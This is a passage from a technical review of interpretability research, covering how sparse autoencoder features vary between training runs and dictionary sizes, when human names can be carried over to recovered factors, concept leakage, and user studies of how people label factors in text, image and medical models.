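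They suggest interpreting groups of features instead of single ones. They group features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active. Similarity of direction was not a reliable guide, because features that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. On Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such grouping unreliable, because many features respond to more than one thing.

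### Larger dictionaries find different features

The user also has to choose the size of the dictionary, and that choice changes the features, apart from any effect of the seed. In a well-known example of what researchers call feature splitting, a small dictionary had a single feature for text in base64, an encoding that writes data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features, one each for letters, digits, and encoded ordinary text.

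Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a larger dictionary does more than split a smaller one's features into finer ones. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken into simpler ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether smaller dictionaries miss features by training eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now included twice. Features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction.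 Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary reconstructed activations especially badly when this feature was active.

The features in the larger dictionaries were not atomic either. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Sparsity favours the nine combinations, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

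Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine simpler ones by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It represented each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. A language model that saw only the labels of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the features of smaller dictionaries. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns miss much of what distinguishes one feature from another.

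It is less clear whether dictionary size affects agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the size from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at an early layer of GPT-2.

Some features change little when the dictionary size changes. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for a network that writes chemical formulas. In the network's early layers, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest counterpart was above 0.92. In the deeper layers, fewer features had counterparts, and broad chemical concepts seemed to split into subtypes.

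### Stable directions with unstable codes

Runs can agree on the dictionary and still disagree about which features are active for a given input. Nelson and colleagues' definition of an identifiable sparse autoencoder therefore covers both. Call the list of feature strengths for an input its code. Given unlimited data, two runs with dictionaries D and D′ must produce codes z and z′ such that

‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖z − Πz′‖ ≤ ε_z

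for almost every input. Here Π changes the order of the features and possibly their signs, and the two ε are small errors.

Two runs can learn the same dictionary of concept directions and still find different concepts in the same input. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, and each input may use two of them. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, each with strength 1, and also the sum of the last two, each with strength about 0.75. One run's encoder could choose the first pair and the other's the second, so a user would see different labels for the same input.

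The ambiguity arises because four directions share a plane, which the restricted isometry condition rules out. Nelson and colleagues' approximate version of the condition covers only the groups of features that are active on some pair of inputs. For a group of n features, they measure the problem by

R = (1/n) Σ cos²(φᵢ, φⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

This is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1.32 for the four directions in the example. They prove that two runs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes if the approximate condition holds, the reconstruction error is small, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. When they later formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found that one assumption was too weak and replaced it.

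They made three changes to the TopK autoencoder. The first allows negative strengths, because ordinary dictionaries often use two features for opposite directions. The second adds R to the training loss, in a form that takes less computation. The third gives the encoder five steps to refine its code instead of one. The table adds these changes one at a time. In each cell, the first number is the average cosine between matched directions. The second number is the overlap between codes, which is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

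| | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| + negative strengths | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| + penalty R | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| + five-step encoder | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

On artificial data, the three changes together make the runs almost identical, but the gains on real networks are smaller and less consistent. With 40 active features, an overlap of 0.40 means that two codes share about 23 features, and 0.63 means about 31. On Pythia-160M, that improvement comes entirely from allowing negative strengths, and the penalty reverses part of it, though the penalty helps on DINOv2. The five-step encoder gives the best reconstruction on both networks, but by these two measures its runs agree less than those of plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that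 this encoder is difficult to train. Their theory describes when runs should agree, but they do not yet have a reliable way to achieve this on real activations.

### Tying the dictionary to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) addresses instability in image networks more directly. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another. Directions in an ordinary dictionary can point anywhere, including places where the network never produces activations. In an archetypal dictionary, each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. To keep the computation manageable, Fel and colleagues average over 32,000 cluster centres instead of all the activations. They also let each direction deviate slightly from its average.

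On DINOv2, the average cosine between matched features in different runs rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while both dictionaries explained about 89% of the variance. Part of the improvement may come from a common starting point. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster centre whatever the seed, so runs that use the same clustering begin with the same dictionary. How much TopK features vary between runs also depends on the training settings, since Nelson and colleagues measured 0.84 for their TopK autoencoders on DINOv2.

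A constraint can make runs agree on the wrong features, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether the features matched known objects. They made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave each dictionary as many features as there were objects in the set. On average, the best archetypal feature for an object detected whether it was present with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would be correct 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so TopK performed less well than its score suggests.

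Archetypal dictionaries may not transfer easily to language. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from them on text. They had more success pooling features from several ordinary runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the features that reappeared most often, and briefly training the result. The pooled dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had slightly better labels, but building it requires training several autoencoders first.

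### Labels from a single run

These results have two possible interpretations. One is that the network has a definite structure, and the seed only determines how a run places its axes within it. The other, which Paulo and Belrose favour, is that a dictionary is one useful way among others of dividing up activation space, none of which is the list of features the network really uses.

The first reading fits the circular and curved concepts well, and probably many of the unstable features in GPT-2. It explains the effects of dictionary size less well. The separate concepts "blue" and "square" are not just another view of the concept "blue square", and even a feature that recurs with every seed may split or merge in a larger dictionary. The second reading therefore seems safer for a dictionary as a whole, though it doesn't imply that the features are arbitrary, since about half of the TopK features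 in GPT-2 recurred in nearly every run.

If the axes are arbitrary, a label from one run, such as "Tuesday and Wednesday", describes only part of a larger concept and may not fit any feature in another run. Users should therefore label the whole group of weekday features. Strengthening one of these features alone may also push the activation off the curve, into a region the network does not normally use.

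If the dictionary is one of several useful descriptions of the network, a feature's label can still be accurate, because it describes when that feature is active. But the user cannot tell how finely the network represents a topic by counting the features on it. A missing feature for deception, for example, also does not show that the network lacks the concept, since another seed or a larger dictionary might reveal one.

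To find out which labels are likely to carry over to another run, a user can train four more autoencoders with different seeds, which takes computing time but no further labelling. Suppose the user keeps a label only if its feature has a match in at least three of the four. A feature that reappears in 95% of runs will pass about 99% of the time, while one that reappears in 5% will pass about once in 2,000. The features that fail are the ones to examine as groups. The user would have to repeat the comparison with a larger dictionary to learn whether the labels also carry over when the dictionary size changes.

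## When a human name can be carried over to a factor

A factor that reappears in every run is still only a column of numbers. To judge whether a word fits it, we need a definition of a correct name. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) propose one in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*.

In this framework, ground-truth factors in the world cause an input, such as a photograph, and two observers, a network and a person, receive it. The network turns the photograph into activations, from which a method may recover factors. The person turns the photograph into concepts. Only the person's concepts have names, so naming a recovered factor means carrying over the name of one of those concepts.

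A person's concepts can differ from the factors in the world. Biological processes in the tree make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them and just see that the apple is red. A method could therefore recover every ground-truth factor and still return some that a person has no word for.

### The name transfer game

Marconato and colleagues describe naming as a game. The person has one knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the network's recovered factors. They turn only the "size" knob and watch the display. If one factor changes, and no other knob changes it, they name that factor "size".

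The game works if the units are aligned with the person's concepts, which requires two things of each unit:

- It depends on one concept only. As long as that concept stays fixed, the unit does not change, whatever happens to the others.
- Its average value rises steadily as the concept increases, or falls steadily.

Several units may track the same concept, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both track temperature. A method that recovers factors up to order and scale meets both conditions if the person has concepts for those factors.

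Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second is an extra requirement. To see why it matters, suppose objects have sizes between 0 and 1, and a unit outputs how far the size is from 0.5.

| Size | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The unit depends only on size, so its DCI disentanglement score can be a perfect 1. But the unit gives the same value for sizes 0.3 and 0.7, and someone who trusted the name "size" would think a falling value meant a shrinking object, when the object may be growing from 0.3 to 0.5. "Unusual size" would be a better name for someone who has that concept. The name "size" would fit only as long as every object was larger than 0.5.

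A test for alignment has to detect this. One option is to compute DCI with a linear predictor, which finds no relation between this unit and size if sizes are spread evenly, but this also underrates units that rise steadily along a curve. Marconato and colleagues prefer to test the two conditions separately. For the second, they suggest checking whether larger changes in the concept go with larger changes in the unit. Here, increasing the size from 0.3 to 0.7 leaves the unit unchanged.

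### Concept leakage

A unit can follow its concept closely and also carry other information, which researchers call concept leakage. They mostly study it in concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict annotated concepts and then base their decisions on those predictions.

Marconato and colleagues give an example using dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes. Suppose a network has learned units for shape and size from annotations. A classifier must then use only these units to decide whether the object is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. Shape and size are irrelevant to that question, so the classifier should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the units must also carry information about position.

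Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) ran a similar experiment in *GlanceNets*. The objects in the training images varied in shape, size and rotation but stayed near the centre, while those in the test images varied in position. A concept bottleneck model had 80% leakage, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect classification, even though every training image was annotated. In a second experiment, the model had one unit for the digit 4 and one for the digit 5. From these two units, a classifier could sort the other eight digits into odd and even with 64% accuracy, or about 28% leakage.

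The network had never seen an off-centre object, so nothing in its training stopped the size unit from changing when the object moved. The 2022 paper's remedy is to detect images unlike the training data and refuse to classify them, without changing the units. This cut leakage on the digits to about 2%. Without that step, the same model's leakage was about 30% on the digits and 98% on dSprites. Naming a factor raises the same problem, because a name that fits on familiar images may not fit on new ones.

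The 2023 paper defines leakage as the improvement in average log-likelihood when the best possible classifier can use the units to predict the answer. If the units carry no information about position, leakage is zero. Zero leakage doesn't imply that the units carry no such information, although Marconato and colleagues state that it does. If the answer depends only on the object's vertical position, the units could carry its horizontal position and leakage would still be zero. Low leakage on one task is therefore weak evidence about leakage on others.

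Checking a unit against annotations can miss leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in its unit for "young". Suppose the unit outputs 0.9 for young people with the team name, 0.7 for other young people, and less than 0.5 for everyone else. Anyone who reads values above 0.5 as "young" will find the unit perfectly accurate, but a classifier can still use the gap between 0.7 and 0.9 to tell which young people have the team name.

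*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) therefore measures information instead of accuracy. One of its scores is based on how much more a unit reveals about the final answer than the true concept does. Another is based on how much more two units reveal about each other than their true concepts reveal about each other. Low scores can also be misleading, as in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), where one model scored almost zero on both because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

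*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault, because annotated concepts are usually incomplete. A model restricted to a list of concepts without "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles, and leakage can supply the missing information. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. This seems a reasonable defence of leakage in a classifier, but it is less help to someone naming factors, who may label a unit "green" when it also responds to scales.

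### Concepts that depend on each other

The game is harder when turning one knob also moves another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so turning the "temperature" knob moves the units for both temperature and colour. Someone who tried only this knob could name both units "temperature". They would have to try more combinations to distinguish the two units, such as painting the metal, which changes the colour unit but not the temperature unit. Marconato and colleagues show that alignment still makes sense for dependent concepts, because units that each follow their own concept also reproduce the dependence between the concepts.

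Other concepts need several units. The cosine and sine in the earlier orientation example each rise and fall over a full turn, so neither alone is aligned with orientation. Marconato and colleagues therefore extend the definition to blocks, or groups of units, that take the name of a concept or a group of related concepts. The person must be able to work back from the units to the concepts and to anticipate how the units will change when the concepts do. Rotating the coordinates of an object's position passes this test. A complicated warping of the plane may fail it even if it loses no information, because people can't predict its effects.

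Whether a name is good also depends on the user. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells lining a surface) to explain a diagnosis, while the word may mean nothing to the patient. A unit that encodes this concept would then be aligned with one of the doctor's concepts but none of the patient's. Annotations from a public data set don't solve this problem, because they record the annotators' concepts, and the annotators may have used even a familiar word differently from the user.

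### Matching factors to annotated concepts

For most real data, nobody can vary the underlying concepts directly. Researchers usually use annotated examples instead, looking for the recovered factor that best agrees with each concept. This can take few examples if the factors are already aligned with the concepts. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, for instance, changing each concept once is enough to find its factor. If the factors are not aligned, Marconato and colleagues estimate that finding the right correspondence could take up to 2²⁰ examples, or about a million.

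In 2022, Marconato and colleagues concluded from the impossibility theorem that alignment requires supervision. Later identifiability results weaken this conclusion for ground-truth factors, because suitable assumptions can replace annotations. But these assumptions are about the data, so a person still has to supply the names.

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses this kind of matching to name finer concepts inside a network trained on coarse ones. For example, a network trained to recognise "contains vegetables" might also represent "contains onions". For each image, the network produces a list of 16 numbers per coarse concept. The method splits these lists into finer groups, either by clustering or with a sparse autoencoder, and compares the groups with a concept bank, a set of annotations not used in training.

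One of the data sets shows pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 6. The coarse concept is whether the first digit is greater than 3, and the bank records the exact value of that digit. The score for a match is the area under the ROC curve. When each image is either in a group or out of it, this area is the average of the share of the concept's images that are inside the group and the share of all other images that are outside it.

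In the clustering version, each group gets the name of the concept with the highest score. Every group therefore gets a name, even if the group corresponds to nothing in the bank. Several groups can also get the same name. Suppose half the 4s are upright and half are slanted, and clustering separates the two kinds. Both groups score (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 for "4" and get that name. Hill and colleagues merge such duplicates before reporting their results, which would discard the difference in slant.

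The sparse autoencoder version works the other way round, matching each concept in the bank to the feature with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.7. The researchers leave unmatched features out of the evaluation and the final model. This avoids forcing a name on every feature, but the threshold is fairly easy to meet. Suppose the seven digits are equally common and a feature is active whenever the first digit is 4, 5 or 6. This feature captures only the coarse concept, yet it scores (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83 for "4" because it is active for every 4 and inactive for four of the six other digits. A feature active only for upright 4s, if those are half of all 4s, scores 0.75, so "4" would be matched to the coarse feature instead.

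Rare concepts can pass the threshold by chance. If a bank has 300 unrelated concepts, each present in 10 of 1,000 images, a random group of 500 images will contain at least nine of the ten images for some concept about 95% of the time, which gives a score just above 0.7. Chance matches are also a risk with dictionaries as large as Hill and colleagues', which had 12,288 features.

The results are still better than such accidents would produce. Across five data sets, the final models predicted the matched concepts with average scores between 0.85 and 0.93. A control model with the same architecture, trained without the discovered groups, scored lower on every data set, between 0.73 and 0.88 after similar matching. The control's scores are high partly because its main task can teach it some of the finer concepts. For instance, adding two digits requires telling them apart. The averages cover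 only matched concepts, so they give no information about the features left out.

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has no such bank, so Hill and colleagues chose the best-scoring of 20,000 English words for each group. This again gives every group a name, but participants in a small user study agreed with the names for only 55% of the images. A safer rule would leave a factor unnamed unless its best score clearly beat the best score with shuffled annotations. It should also require testing the factor on images that share the coarse concept, to distinguish "4" from "greater than 3".

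### Aligned names and the network's own computation

Alignment concerns the relation between a person's concepts and the recovered factors. Marconato and colleagues use a separate term, faithfulness, for whether those factors reflect what the network computes. The name transfer game only tests how the units respond when the input changes. In the heated metal example, the units for temperature and colour both change when the metal in the picture gets hotter. But if someone raises the value of the temperature unit inside the network, the colour unit may not change. In that case, a person who had named both units correctly would still wrongly expect the colour unit to change.

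*From Isolation to Entanglement* also found, in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, that strengthening a feature matched to one concept can change others. The researchers used sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most sparse autoencoder features were informative about only one of these four concepts, though each concept was typically spread over about ten features. The researchers strengthened the feature that best matched each concept and divided the change in that concept by the total change in the other three. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder, so the side effects together outweighed the intended effect. That total combines several small side effects, which the researchers may have exaggerated by setting each feature to five times its highest normal value. Still, a feature named "past tense" because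 it is active on past-tense sentences may change more than the tense when someone strengthens it.

The person may also lack the concept that a factor represents. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. A diver descending into the ocean gets closer to both poles, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. Matching a factor for depth to the nearest concept this person has would label it as distance from one of the poles.

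Parisini and colleagues look for contradictions of this kind. Two known concepts and an unnamed factor are "frustrated" if the known concepts oppose each other while the factor relates to both in the same direction, or if they agree while the factor relates to them in opposite directions. The comparison gives more weight to directions that affect the network's prediction. In 50 simulations of each geometry, this measure of frustration was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while ordinary similarity between directions did not reliably distinguish them. The method can reveal that a vocabulary is incomplete, but it finds only missing concepts that produce a contradiction. On the simulated flat Earth, depth has no relation to either distance, so the test would not flag it even though the person has no word for it.

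## How people label recovered factors

In the name transfer game, a person changes one concept at a time and watches how the factors respond. In practice, people usually start from a factor instead. They look at inputs on which it is strong, or at what happens when it changes, and guess the concept. Their guess depends heavily on how the factor is displayed, and every display leaves out some information.

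### Strongest examples

Most tools show the inputs on which a factor is most active. These are often the clearest examples, but they can make a factor look narrower than it is. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a network that sorts news articles into four topics. One feature was most active on words like "weapons" and "bombs" in passages about nuclear arms. It also responded more weakly to troops, threats and military operations in general. Another feature seemed to be about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker examples included the verb "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space.

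Weak activations tend to be noisier and less important, so "nuclear weapons" may still be a reasonable label. But it can mislead when combined with statistics about the feature. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, SAEfarer, also reports how often the network misclassifies the articles that activate a feature, including those that activate it only weakly. A user could therefore see "nuclear weapons" next to an error rate that comes mostly from articles about other conflicts.

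SAEfarer shows text snippets containing the most active word and a few words on either side, but the activation can depend on parts of the article outside the snippet. Someone who copies the snippet into the tool's test box may therefore get a different activation.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the tool in two-hour sessions with five PhD students who work on interpretability. The students commonly asked to see the whole article, sometimes to understand a feature and sometimes to check whether the article's topic annotation was wrong. They could not interpret some features, and they could not reproduce the behaviour of others with their own sentences. The sessions did not compare the students' labels, so they do not measure how much the students agreed.

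### Examples across the range, and sweeps

Adding examples where a factor is weak shows the person what the factor does not respond to. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a display with eight images each for low, medium and high values of a factor. The images in a group also differ in many other ways, so the person has to work out which differences matter.

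A sweep starts from one input and changes a single factor in steps while holding the rest fixed, so any visible change comes from that factor. This requires a decoder or a similar network. Ross and colleagues showed five rows of seven images, with each row sweeping the same factor from a different starting point.

Sweeps can be confusing even when the factor is simple. A shape turned by 1 degree looks almost the same as one turned by 359, so people had trouble telling low values of rotation from high ones. In a data set of curves that each add a wave to a straight line, changing the wave's frequency has hardly any visible effect if the wave is nearly flat.

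The layout of the images also affects labelling. Participants struggled to label the horizontal position of a shape, probably because the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images. They almost always labelled vertical position correctly.

### Sliders for every factor

In the main experiment, Ross and colleagues asked people to rebuild a target image by moving sliders, one for each factor, while the decoder redrew the picture. On dSprites, participants succeeded when the picture and the target overlapped by 90%, and could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds. People can go almost straight to the target if they know that one slider controls size and another controls height, but they have to experiment if each slider changes several things at once.

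For each data set, fifteen Amazon Mechanical Turk workers tried three models with five targets each. One model used the true factors, one was a VAE, and one was a plain autoencoder with no penalty to encourage disentanglement.

| | DCI, shapes | Targets completed, shapes | DCI, curves | Targets completed, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |
| VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
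| Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |

People did better with the more disentangled models, which is some evidence that DCI measures a property that matters to users. But even with the true factors, they failed to complete a quarter of the shapes, so the completion rate must also reflect patience and skill with the sliders.

Ross and colleagues compared this with a simpler task, in which people saw an image and guessed whether one hidden factor was low, medium or high. They could consult example images or sweeps while answering. This task barely separated the models. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. With example images of shapes, people were right 75% of the time for the true factors and 61% for the autoencoder, but on the curves they were right 65% of the time for the true factors and 81% for the autoencoder.

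A person can predict a factor's value quite well and still have no label for it. Interviews with three students suggest why. The students matched the image to the examples by eye, without forming any idea of what the factor meant. The autoencoder's examples for one level sometimes looked so alike that matching was trivial.

In the slider task, students who didn't understand a model would move each slider in turn until the match stopped improving. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. But this method was slow, which is partly why the task still distinguished between the models.

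The sliders also showed that some factors were partly mixed. One student using the VAE trained on shapes noticed that two sliders moved the shape diagonally, which meant the model had encoded position, but along axes that people don't normally use.

### What people wrote about handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then used images of handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. Workers completed 38% of the targets with a plain autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 62% with a β-TCVAE, and 73% with a β-TCVAE also trained on annotations of each image's digit. These figures exclude workers who didn't rebuild any images, which probably inflates the harder models' scores.

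Ten students did the same task while thinking aloud, and could type a label next to each slider. Five of them used versions with five sliders. The annotated model also had a set of buttons. The table gives some of the students' labels.

| Model | Control | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE with digit annotations | Buttons | "number", "Digit", "Class", "digit" |
| | Slider 2 | "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate", "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
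| | Slider 5 | "left", "Thick", "paint black", "line thickness/focus but white" |
| β-TCVAE | Slider 1 | "thickness", "0-1", "closedness", "2-0" |
| | Slider 5 | "ccw", "6-7", "7-6?" |

Users agree most clearly on the digit itself, the one factor the model had learned from annotations. Their agreement on rotation is more interesting, because nobody had annotated it. For the same model's last slider, "Thick" and "paint black" may describe one change in different words, but "left" seems to describe a different change.

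Labels such as "6-7" describe the change a person saw in a particular digit. Someone who starts from a 2 sees a different change from someone who starts from a 0, so two people can write different labels for the same slider and both be accurate. One student compared the experience to a game in which you know what you mean but there is no agreed word for it.

For the plain autoencoder, only about one student in five could label a given slider. There was practically nothing to compare.

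Rebuilding images becomes harder as the number of sliders grows, and Ross and colleagues warn that a hundred might overwhelm people. A sparse autoencoder with thousands of features would far exceed that number, unless people were shown only the few features active on a given input.

### Effects on the output

Some displays also show how a factor relates to what the network predicts. SAEfarer plots the probability of each news topic against the strength of a feature. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that this shows only a correlation. A feature for sports statistics tends to be active when the network predicts "sports", but the network might be relying on other features that are active in the same articles.

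StylEx, introduced by Lang and others in *Explaining in Style* (2021), changes the image and runs the classifier again. It trains an image generator to redraw photographs so that the classifier's output stays nearly the same. The generator has thousands of internal coordinates, and StylEx searches for the ones that affect the classifier most. It then animates a photograph by changing one coordinate and shows the classifier's probability in the corner. For a classifier that judges age from portraits, a user can watch glasses appear on a face and see how the probability of "young" changes.

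The recovered factors in this case belong to the generator. They show that the classifier reacts to some visible change, but not which of its activations are responsible. The list of factors may also be incomplete. Changing at most ten factors reversed the age classifier's decision on 94% of portraits, but reversed a cat-and-dog classifier's decision on only 25% of pictures. Someone who correctly labelled all ten factors for cats and dogs would still miss much of what that classifier uses.

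### Finding the intruder

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised a much simpler test, which needs only examples, in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They designed it for topic models, which find themes in a collection of unannotated documents. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities. It corresponds to a recovered factor, and its most probable words are its strongest examples.

The test takes a topic's five most probable words and adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but common in another. A person then tries to pick out the intruder. Given "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people choose "apple". If the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and will be right about one time in six. The intruder is common in another topic so that people can't spot it merely because it is rare.

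Chang and colleagues had eight people judge each topic from three kinds of topic model, trained on *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles. The model that was generally best at predicting the words of new documents produced the topics that did worst in the intruder test. The test itself may explain part of this result. The model allows topics to be correlated, so the intruder may come from a closely related topic and fit in too well. Sparse autoencoders show a similar gap between reconstructing activations and recovering known features.

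A second version of the test checks how the model applies its topics to a document. People saw the title and opening of an article along with four topics, and had to pick out the one that the model had not assigned to it. This was easy for an article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, and hard for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. The two versions test different things, because a model can produce topics whose words belong together and still assign those topics to the wrong documents.

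Later researchers adapted the first version to images. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, used it to test ACE, their method for clustering image patches. Thirty people each looked for the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time for groups ACE had found and 97% of the time for concepts people had annotated. ACE discards the patches least like the rest of their group, which probably makes intruders easier to spot.

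De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, ran a similar test on a classifier that learns its own concepts while it learns to classify. In one of their example questions, the intruder is the only bird among five animals and also the only one with a black coat. A person thinking about birds and a person thinking about colour will both choose it. Success in this test shows that the examples look alike to people, but not in what respect.

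### Choosing the same word

Asking people to label a group of patches is a harder test of agreement than asking them to pick the more meaningful group. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants two sets of four patches, one from an ACE group and one chosen at random from photographs of the same class, and asked which was more meaningful. Participants chose the ACE group 96% of the time, then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

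For one group of patches, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The labels of two participants picked at random would have matched only about 46% of the time. The choice of label also affects which images belong in the group. A photograph of a body with the head out of frame should belong if "person" is right but not if "face" is right.

People agreed on labels more often in *Explaining in Style*. Participants watched four animations of the same factor and described the most prominent change in one to four words. All of them used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's top factor. Across the face and pet classifiers, every factor but one had a word that appeared in all its descriptions. An earlier method picked factors from a generator trained without the classifier, and fewer than half of those had such a word.

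Animations may well be easier to label than patches because they isolate what changes, but the comparison isn't fair. People have more chances to overlap when they give four words than when they give one, and the researchers chose faces and pets because ordinary people were likely to describe them in similar words. The instructions also asked only for the most prominent change, so everyone can agree on "glasses" even if the same coordinate slightly alters the skin.

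De Santis and colleagues asked people to name each concept in one or two words, or to write "no pattern" if they couldn't. Without that option, people may invent a label for a group that has no pattern. The 72 participants each answered 18 questions, half about the new classifier and half about BotCL, an earlier model that also learns concepts without annotations. Besides finding intruders and writing labels, participants chose an image that belonged with four others.

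The new classifier's concepts did better on all three tasks, with a reported advantage of up to 25% in finding intruders and up to 64% in completing sets. A language model converted the labels into vectors, and their similarity was measured by how close the vectors were. The similarity was up to 0.35 higher for the new classifier.

These are the largest differences rather than averages, and with nine questions per model, each task can have used only a few concepts. Measuring similarity by vectors gives partial credit for near-synonyms, which seems sensible, but it may also give credit for opposites. For example, the classifier had learned one concept for dark backgrounds and another for light ones, and a language model may well produce similar vectors for the two phrases.

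### Experts and medical images

Everyday words are often not enough to label factors recovered from medical images. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight classifiers of retinal photographs, external eye photographs and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then viewed each factor as five animated images and interpreted it.

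The clinicians first wrote down what was changing. The social scientists could see the clinicians' notes when they added their own comments, and everyone read all the notes before a joint discussion. The panel generally reached agreement. This is weaker evidence than agreement between people who work separately, because the first description may have influenced the others. Lang and colleagues don't report how often the initial readings matched.

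People sometimes interpreted the same factor differently. One factor raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. The machine-learning researchers called it "eye makeup". The medical expert suggested that makeup was a proxy for sex, because women wear it more often and tend to have lower haemoglobin. The wider panel noticed that only black eyeliner was changing, in thickness and density, and asked whether the result would hold for people with darker skin or for eyeliner of other colours. Each reading was more specific than the last and suggested a different check.

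Another factor controlled the thickness of the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. A thicker ring made the classifier less likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar. Before the medical experts knew this, they expected the opposite, reasoning that a thicker ring meant an older patient, and an older patient probably had worse control.

Researchers who knew the data proposed that the older patients in it tend to be healthier because the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this. The description of the ring was correct, but the first explanation of why it mattered was wrong. The experts might not have noticed the mistake if they had known the direction from the start, since people can easily think of a reason for either result.

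Some factors remained partly unexplained. A classifier that predicted patients' recorded race from chest X-rays was less likely to predict "Black" when the collarbones appeared higher relative to the lungs. Collarbones look higher on X-rays taken with portable machines at a hospital bedside. The panel expected Black patients to have more of these X-rays because they have higher hospitalisation rates, and so expected the opposite effect. In this data set, however, bedside images made up 76% of white patients' X-rays and 69% of Black patients' X-rays, which might account for the result. An explanation based on curvature of the spine also predicted the opposite of the observed effect. Lang and colleagues conclude that a complete explanation needs further work.

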